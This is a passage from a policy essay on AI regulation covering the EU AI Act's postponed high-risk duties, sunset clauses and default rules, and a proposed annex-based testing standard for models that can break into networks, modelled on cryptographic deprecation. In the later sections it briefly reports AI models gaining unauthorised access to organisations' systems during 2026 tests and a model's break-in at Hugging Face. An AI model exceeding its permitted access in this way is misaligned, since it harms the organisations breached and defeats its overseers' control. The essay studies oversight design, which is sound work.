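The AI Act has a separate set of duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some are stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Others are safety components in products such as medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to product components a year later.

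The Act describes these requirements in general terms. The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Regulators presume that a company following such a standard complies with the matching part of the law. The early and late entries in this table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

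| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission sets a new deadline of August 2025 |
| August 2025 | The standards bodies miss that too |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement becomes law, six days before the first duties were due |
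| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears, on quality management |
| 2 December 2027 | New start date for stand-alone systems, 16 months late |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date for product components, 12 months late |

The Commission requested the standards 14 months before the EU published the final Act, so the committees started work without a settled text. They also had little to lose by being late, since missing the deadline did not end their mandate or bring in a substitute. The delay eventually led to more time for the companies the standards were meant to guide.

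The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) attributed the proposed delay to the missing standards, a lack of guidance for companies, and member states' slowness in appointing regulators and the bodies that would check products. The Commission argued that starting on time would raise costs and slow innovation. It estimated that its whole package of changes, including the delay, would save between €297 million and €433 million.

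The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical and saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested". That is hard to accept, since it could, for example, have compared a full delay with starting on time and enforcing the rules gently at first. The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, since the scope and content of the rules would stay the same. But people who apply for jobs or loans during the extra 16 months will not have the protection the original date would have given them.

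The Commission had wanted the duties to begin a set time after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the Council dropped that condition and fixed the start at those two dates. In the final law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they also urged the Commission to have the support ready "in due time", but set no consequence if it does not.

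Fixed dates are easier to plan for and don't give companies a reason to slow down the standards, which industry experts help to write. But the new dates will arrive whether or not the standards are finished, which could bring the same pressure for another delay. When the first standard appeared, the rest were still in development and the first new start date was 14 months away.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", writing that "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". Supporters of the high-risk duties could make a similar complaint, because postponing the duties did not make them clearer. The law firm Loyens & Loeff also notes that the new dates leave the substance of the Act's approach unchanged. Raposo's criticism is largely fair for the high-risk duties, although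 the amending law removed some overlapping rules for machinery and simplified paperwork for smaller companies.

### Companies that were ready, and products already on sale

Many companies welcomed the delay, including banks that use AI to assess borrowers (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). But a company that had prepared for August 2026 had already paid for work that its slower competitors could now put off, and it may have to redo some of that work when the standards appear. StartCom raised the same kind of objection in 2013, when certificate authorities discussed postponing the end of short RSA keys. The EU postponement became law so late that a cautious company had to prepare for a deadline it expected to change. If companies conclude that EU deadlines tend to slip, fewer will prepare early for the next one.

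The delay also has a permanent effect, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. Suppose two companies make similar software for screening job applicants, and one makes its first sale on 1 December 2027 and the other a day later. The first company can keep selling its software to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The second has to comply from the start.

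The EU extended the exemption to stand-alone systems launched during the extra 16 months when it moved the start date. Certificate authorities that kept selling SHA-1 certificates before the ban also added to the stock of old products, but those certificates had expiry dates. Most exempt AI systems have no end date, though those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. Ordinary software updates may bring many other systems under the rules, but the exemption gives companies a reason to avoid major improvements.

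The same law gave a much shorter grace period to systems that generate text, images, audio or video. Their makers must mark the output as artificial, and those with systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The law also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on the same day, less than five months after the EU adopted it. The EU can evidently tighten its rules quickly when governments agree that a harm is urgent, even in a law meant to reduce burdens.

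### Expiry dates in AI laws

AI laws rarely contain a real sunset clause, but Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 does. It requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. The act was due to expire in May 2025, but the state legislature extended it to July 2027. The European Commission's power over the AI Act's compute threshold also has an expiry date, but this is a sunset clause in form only, because the power renews by default.

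Expiry can also allow more regulation. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. If the ban had become law, states could have enforced those laws again when it expired.

### If nobody acts

Every rule with a date has a default, which is what happens if nobody makes a decision in time.

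| Default | Example | Whom it favours | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule continues unchanged | The AI Act's compute threshold | Companies that have adapted to the rule, or whose products it misses | The rule goes out of date without anyone having to defend it |
| The rule lapses | Utah's disclosure law | Opponents of the rule | Protection disappears because legislators cannot agree |
| The rule tightens | NIST's expiry dates for key lengths | People the rule protects, and companies that prepare early | Many companies are not ready, so the authority postpones the date |
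| The rule loosens | The cost requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047 | Developers, as computing gets cheaper | A model stops being covered although it is still dangerous |

Whether a rule continues or expires by default determines which side has to win a vote. If it continues, a company that benefits from an outdated version only has to block the update. If it expires, opponents who could never have repealed it only have to block the renewal. Delay therefore helps whoever prefers the default, and a well-funded industry usually has the money to cause delay.

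When a rule tightens by default, companies that want more time have to persuade someone to grant it. The EU's high-risk duties were also due to start automatically, and postponing them required the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, yet the two passed the new law in less than eight months. A default that tightens therefore depends on the authority's willingness to enforce it when many companies are unprepared. The payment-card council had faced the same problem with old versions of TLS.

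Each renewal date also gives lobbyists a chance to press for changes. Baugus and Bose expected to find that state legislators used the threat of closure mainly to attract donations and political support. They found some signs of this, but the evidence was weak in many states. AI companies have much more at stake than most licensing boards, so the risk may be greater for an AI law.

### Planning how to learn

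A review can only be as good as the evidence available to it. In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed American health, safety and environmental rules for examples of "planned adaptation" and found few. They used the term for programmes that both produce new knowledge about a risk and revise their rules in response.

The EPA introduced a limit on fine particles in the air in 1997 and was due to review it by 2002. Congress then funded research into how the particles harm people, which gave the review much better evidence. The review ended in 2006 with a stricter daily limit. If it had finished on time, it would have had less research to use.

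Daniels describes a 1976 proposal by Robert Biller to begin policies as trials with "short time and money tethers" and correct them based on the results. The legal scholar Gersen argues that temporary laws can have a similar advantage, since legislators vote again once they know more. Both approaches help little unless someone collects the results.

A BTW Media article applies this thinking to internet security standards. It proposes a latest date for each review and events that would bring it forward, such as a new attack, a serious incident or signs that operators are bypassing a safeguard. It also proposes stating in advance what happens if the review is late or the evidence is missing. For example, a temporary exception would end, but a ban on a broken algorithm would stay. This seems better than a single default for a whole document. An exception should probably end if nobody can show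 that it is still needed, but a lack of new data does not make a broken algorithm safe.

The article also warns that a supplier effectively controls the review if it alone can measure how people use a technology and it can withhold the figures. AI regulators face the same problem with developers.

Of the AI laws, California's SB 53 comes closest to planned adaptation because it requires both incident reports and yearly advice on updating its definitions. But the legislature does not have to act on the advice.

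## Designing an AI standard from this record

This table gives the four dates for the main cryptographic cases. The last column counts calendar years from the first successor to the ban.

| Old version | Weakness known | Successor standardised | Old version disallowed | Old version actually gone | Years from successor to ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1999 (Triple DES) | 2007 | Some use left in 2019 | 8 |
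| Triple DES | 1990s | 2001 | 2024 | Not yet, since decrypting old data is still allowed | 23 |
| 1,024-bit RSA signatures | 2005 | 2000 (longer keys allowed) | 2014 | 2015 in Firefox | 14 |
| MD5 certificates | About 1995 | 1995 | End of 2008, when authorities stopped | 2011 in Chrome | 13 |
| SHA-1 website certificates | 2005 | Before 2005 | 2016 | 2017 in the main browsers | 11 or more |
| SSL 3.0 | 2014 at the latest | 1999 | 2015 | Almost 25% of servers left in 2018 | 16 |
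| TLS 1.0 | 2011 | 2006 | 2021 | About 22% of surveyed addresses left in 2024 | 15 |
| RSA and elliptic curves, against quantum computers | 1994 | 2024 | 2036 (planned) | Still in general use | 12 |

The date for MD5's successor comes from CITP's *RIP, SHA-1*. The 2019 entry for DES comes from *Identifying Research Challenges in Post Quantum Cryptography Migration and Cryptographic Agility* (2019), which lists RC4, MD5 and DES as long-deprecated algorithms still in use and calls the failure to eliminate them "particularly notable".

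In five of the eight rows, a successor already existed when the weakness became known. In four of those five, the ban still took another 9 to 13 years. An AI standard therefore needs rules for retiring old versions as much as a way to write new ones.

### Earlier comparisons

Several writers have compared AI standards with computer security, though mostly with security in general. *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes* (Ivezic, 2026) puts AI governance roughly where the security industry was in 2001. The industry later built institutions, such as oversight of testing firms, so that a vendor's own judgment was no longer the only one that counted. Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, wants AI policy to copy security's adaptable standards. *Four Observations on AI Evaluations from BlueDot Unit 3*, a blog post by l3ragio, compares AI evaluation with cryptography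 in the early 1980s, when the field had plenty of techniques but no shared definition of soundness.

*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published proposal. It lists seven reasons to retire a test, including saturation, leaked answers and a high rate of errors. Whoever retires a test would publish a report giving the affected version, the reasons, the timetable, any replacement and guidance on reading past results. Test developers could appeal. In the European Union, the AI Office would keep a list of retired safety tests, and companies would have to update their models' documentation after a notice. The paper uses "deprecation" to mean that people should stop using a test for current and future models, which is closer to disallowing it. It leaves the exact cut-offs to others.

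None of these writers proposes the rule below. It is an inference from the cryptographic and AI cases, and its numbers are invented.

### A rule for models that can break into networks

Suppose a law covers AI models that let people without expert skills break into well-defended computer networks. Its main text describes this danger and requires the developer of such a model to check who its users are, watch for attacks and protect the model from theft. These duties begin when the developer's own staff start using the model. The main text also names the body in charge but contains no test scores.

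The scores are in a numbered annex. Annex 1 has 100 private hacking tasks and sets the threshold at 40 solved. It specifies the harness and the budget, exempts models trained with very little compute, and describes the safeguards for the next level of danger before any model has reached it. The rule could then work like this:

1. On 1 January 2027 Annex 1 takes effect, with an end date of 30 June 2028.
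2. In September 2027 a third new model solves more than 85 of the tasks. The law treats this as a sign of saturation and gives the body 60 days to respond.
3. In November 2027 the body publishes Annex 2, with harder tasks, and deprecates Annex 1. For four months developers run both tests, and a model that crosses either threshold needs the safeguards.
4. In March 2028 the body disallows Annex 1. A public register shows which models have results only from the old test and when their developers must retest them.

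If the body had done nothing, Annex 1 would have expired on 30 June 2028. A low score on it would then no longer have exempted a model from the safeguards, so every model above the compute limit would have needed them until Annex 2 appeared.

| Part of the rule | Best supporting case | Strength of the support |
|---|---|---|
| Stable main text | The IETF's companion documents | Moderate, since it rests mainly on expert advice |
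| Numbered annex | The corrected version of FrontierMath | Strong |
| Graded notice with dates | NIST's schedule for key lengths, and the undated SHA-1 recommendation | Strong for setting dates, weak for keeping to them |
| Overlap between versions | METR's two sets of tasks | Moderate |
| Floor | Export-grade ciphers | Strong in cryptography, untested in AI |
| Named body that can act | Chrome's plan for SHA-1 | Strong, if the body uses its power |
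| Measuring use of the old version | Google's certificate logs | Moderate |
| Default if nobody acts | Certificates that expire | Moderate, since authorities can postpone a date |

One reason to keep the main text general, given in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), is that it was still unclear what regulators should require of leading AI developers, and targets may have to change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise recommends thresholds that are "flexible and readily updated". In the United States, a statute often contains a broad definition and an agency keeps a more detailed one, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Courts currently accept this if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for failing this test only twice, both times in 1935. Some commentators expect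 a stricter test, so the main text should explain what the annex is for and what the responsible body has to consider.

Sixty days would be very fast for an American agency, but agencies sometimes use shortcuts the law allows. In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the normal 30-day wait for a rule on exports of AI chips to China.

The body needs the power to replace the kind of test as well as the score. At the National Academies workshop, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin described how the IETF designed protocols to negotiate a hash function when only two existed. Even the IETF's experts "tried hard and got it wrong", and older systems could not recognise the newer ones.

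Version numbers matter because small changes are easy to miss. *Silent Revision* (2026) sets old and new wordings of company frameworks side by side. One threshold first covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. It later covered only a model that "has been used" to do so, which means it applies only after the acceleration has happened.

METR provided a good example of an overlap in January 2026, when it enlarged its set of timed tasks and published the old and new estimates together (METR, 2026). For models since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old set and every 131 days on the new one. Without the comparison, readers might have mistaken the change of test for faster progress.

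In TLS, supporting two versions at once let attackers choose the weaker one. The example avoids this by counting the stricter result. It also needs minimum safeguards that no developer, customer or regulator can agree to waive, even if a rival has released a similar model without them. At the National Academies workshop, the cryptographer Matthew Green called agility "our Achilles' heel", but he also gave a case in which "agility saves the day", where operators had stopped an attack on TLS by switching off one feature.

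Anterola and colleagues point out that a developer's own safeguards do less good if others lack comparable ones. Thresholds are also so hard to compare that a company can claim to match its competitors' commitments when it may not. A single law with a minimum standard and one set of tests would deal with both problems among the companies it covers, but it would not bind other developers.

### How far a rule falls behind

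A rule's worst-case staleness is the yearly rate of change multiplied by the total delay:

*S* = *r* × (*I* + *D* + *N*)

Here *r* is the rate of change, *I* the time between reviews, *D* the time needed for a decision and *N* the notice period. If a development comes just after one review, any change to the standard has to wait for the next review, then the decision, then the end of the notice period. The formula is simple arithmetic and assumes a steady rate.

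If the decision and the notice each take six months, the total delay is two years with a yearly review and six years with a review every five years. The rates in this table come from Epoch AI, METR and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

| Measure | Yearly rate | Worst case with a yearly review | Worst case with a five-yearly review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points | 28 points | 84 points |
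| METR's time horizon | 2.8 doublings | 5.6 doublings, or 48-fold | 16.7 doublings, or about 110,000-fold |
| Training compute of leading models | 2 doublings | 4 doublings, or 16-fold | 12 doublings, or 4,096-fold |

On Epoch AI's index, 28 points is about the gap between the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Moonshot's Kimi K3 of July 2026. The five-yearly figure is more than twice the gap between the first GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released more than three years later. Nobody can forecast AI six years ahead by extending a straight line, but even if progress were half as fast, a five-yearly review would be far too slow.

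More frequent reviews would shorten the delay, but even if the body reviewed the annex continuously, the decision and the notice would still take a year, and each new version would be 14 points out of date when it took effect. The body should therefore set each threshold for the models it expects when the notice period ends. It can also shorten the notice, but companies would then have less time to prepare.

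### When a review date is too late

METR's enlarged set of tasks went out of date before a yearly review would have begun. On 8 May 2026, just over three months after introducing the tasks, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A rule with a 24-hour threshold would have had no reliable test. With a yearly review, six months to decide and six months' notice, a replacement would have taken effect in January 2028.

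Some events can start the process sooner, such as several models scoring close to the maximum, a new harness that raises scores sharply, or a serious incident involving a model that had scored below the threshold. If the body notices the problem within a month, takes two more to decide and gives one month's notice, the delay is at most four months and the standard is less than 5 points out of date on Epoch AI's index.

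A trigger for early testing has to be sensitive enough to fire before the next scheduled test. *Silent Revision* quotes one company's framework, in which the company planned to test models every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. If performance is measured by METR's time horizon, a sixfold rise would take about 11 months at the recent rate. The early test would happen only if the horizon started doubling in less than about 35 days.

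An event trigger also depends on somebody reporting the event. Ivezic describes how Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests in 2026. The earliest case was in April, but Anthropic found it only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted a review. Public research can set off a trigger faster when anyone can check the result. The designers of HAWK withdrew it one day after Anthropic published its attack. A rule needs regular reviews as well, because gradual changes and unreported incidents may never trigger one.

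### Replaying 2023 to 2026

If a law like the example had taken effect in October 2023, it would have changed little at first. Evaluators had few tests of dangerous abilities, and Annex 1 would probably have contained some poor guesses, as Anthropic's first policy did. The law would also have needed to be a statute rather than an executive order, because a new president can revoke an order, as Trump did with Biden's.

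Requiring the Commission to publish a decision by a set date would probably have made a difference in Europe by 2025. The Commission already had the power to change the 10^25 threshold, and researchers had proposed raising it to 10^26 with regular reviews, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports. The Commission might have kept the old figure, but it would have had to explain why before enforcement began in August 2026.

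The saturation trigger would have helped less than one might expect. Anthropic's published scores and release dates suggest that a third Claude model passed 85% on Cybench on 17 February 2026, which would have given the body until mid-April to respond. Anthropic decided in April, without any legal duty, that the test was no longer informative enough. The trigger would still have required every developer to change tests, including those with less interest in doing so.

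That same February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause because other developers might not pause. A floor covering all its main competitors would have removed much of that concern. But a floor covering only American companies would not have addressed its concern about foreign ones, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic would have kept its promise.

In June 2026 a US executive order invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release. AEI reports that the order set a voluntary testing period of 30 days, shorter than an earlier draft had proposed. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, so 30 days may be enough for a tester that has suitable tasks ready, but not for one that has to write them first. The example standard would have made testing compulsory and had the tasks ready in advance.

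The example law would probably have made the largest difference that summer, because its annex would already have listed the safeguards that OpenAI had to work out for Astra in less than four weeks. The law might still not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Its duties would have covered internal use, but OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, and a developer that does not test a model early enough will not know that the duties apply.

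### Where the comparison breaks down

Ciphers only get weaker over time, so a standards body that tightens a cryptographic rule is unlikely to have to reverse the change. The trigger for an AI requirement, however, can turn out to be too strict or too lax. *Certified Safe* (2024) warns that as computing gets cheaper, enough firms could cross a fixed compute threshold to overwhelm the regulator.

The body must therefore be able to loosen the annex too, but it should do so more slowly. A threshold that is too strict delays developers and costs them money until the body corrects it, while one that is too loose may allow a release that nobody can reverse. The body could tighten a threshold after a month's notice, but loosen one only after publishing its evidence and getting it reviewed by outsiders. This would tend to make thresholds stricter over time, so developers who have evidence that a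 threshold covers harmless models should be able to demand a decision by a fixed date.

A more serious difference is that AI has no gatekeeper like the browsers. Grindal (2024) describes how browser makers and certificate authorities govern the web's certificates through industry bodies, without a state in charge. An AI developer, by contrast, can run its own model and sell access directly to customers.

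Access to a large market is probably the best substitute. The European Union could bar the sale of models whose only test results come from an expired annex. But the EU has to be willing to enforce its dates, and it postponed its high-risk rules days before they were due.

Government purchasing could work sooner because a buyer can put the current annex in a contract. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) draws lessons for AI purchasing from cybersecurity purchasing rules. Such a requirement applies only to companies that want government business, but they often sell the same models to other customers.

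Private contracts can also work, as in the payment-card industry. According to *Why Organizations Need to Become Crypto-Agile and What that Means*, an unsigned blog post, the industry finished moving away from early TLS in 2018, two years before browsers dropped the old versions. The post credits annual assessments and set dates, although the industry had already postponed the deadline by two years. RAND reviewed seven American security regimes for lessons on protecting AI laboratories and found that both federal agencies and industry consortia ran oversight, so a private body could handle part of it.

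Insurance seems weaker. An insurer could charge more, or refuse cover, if a developer relied on an expired test. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are few records of catastrophic harm from AI. The largest losses could also exceed what any insurer can pay.

AI standards are easier to replace than cryptographic ones. Two programs need a common version of TLS to communicate, but AI models can work well under different safety tests, so a developer can move to Annex 2 without cutting off its customers. The law can therefore use a flag day, and the four-month overlap in the example is only for comparing scores. Retiring an AI test should therefore probably take less time than the 11 years or more in the first table, provided that somebody has written the next test.

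Released model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to deal with than old certificates because they don't expire, and people can keep and copy them indefinitely. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 when it appeared in September 2024. Just over four months later, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which scored about 140. A new annex can bind companies that host such a model, but it can do little about private copies.

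A model whose developer plans to release its weights should therefore have to meet a lower threshold, with a margin for the better tools people will later use with it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later refinements are worth 5 to 20 times a model's training compute, which suggests that this margin should be large.

The cryptographic record may also be too encouraging, because cryptographers could at least agree on how to measure strength. Replacing tests on time will not help much if they measure the wrong thing. The US government's Orange Book, which set criteria for testing whether commercial computer systems were secure, is a more worrying precedent. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recounts that the government and vendors invested a great deal in it before largely abandoning both the criteria and the security model behind them. Baker, in *Learning from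 other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls the wider effort to set security standards and test systems against them "at best a partial success".

### Legal certainty and small firms

Frequent rule changes make it harder for companies to plan, and large firms can absorb the cost more easily. METR runs about 1,000 attempts for each time-horizon evaluation, and its staff check suspicious results by hand. Each new annex would require about as much work from a small developer with one model as from a company with a hundred times its revenue. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) calls unnecessary duties on harmless models a "compliance tax", but also argues for a legal definition of frontier AI that the government updates regularly in consultation with industry.

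The example limits the uncertainty by keeping the duties in the main text and announcing most changes in advance. Companies can plan more easily for a threshold that changes on a known date than for one the Commission might change at any time. Unexpected postponements also reduce legal certainty, and they mainly hurt the companies that prepared early.

The standard needs separate measures to limit costs for small firms. The compute limit exempts most of them, and the body could run the tests itself or pay an independent tester. Healey (2026), in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*, argues that automation and continuous testing could make security regulation faster and cheaper. This would work better for automated hacking tasks than for biology tests that need human experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that the burden of an audit is impossible to judge without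 knowing which standards the auditors apply, so the body should estimate the cost of each annex before adopting it.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns influence. Each new annex gives developers another chance to lobby, and the largest developers know most about the tests. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that AI evaluations borrow the authority of standards without the deliberation and representation that make standards legitimate. They describe evaluations as released ad hoc, often with little concern for conflicts of interest. The body should therefore publish who wrote each test and who paid for it, and include people who do not work for developers. It should also issue only one planned annex a year and save emergency changes for the events listed in the law, since those changes give small firms the least time to respond.
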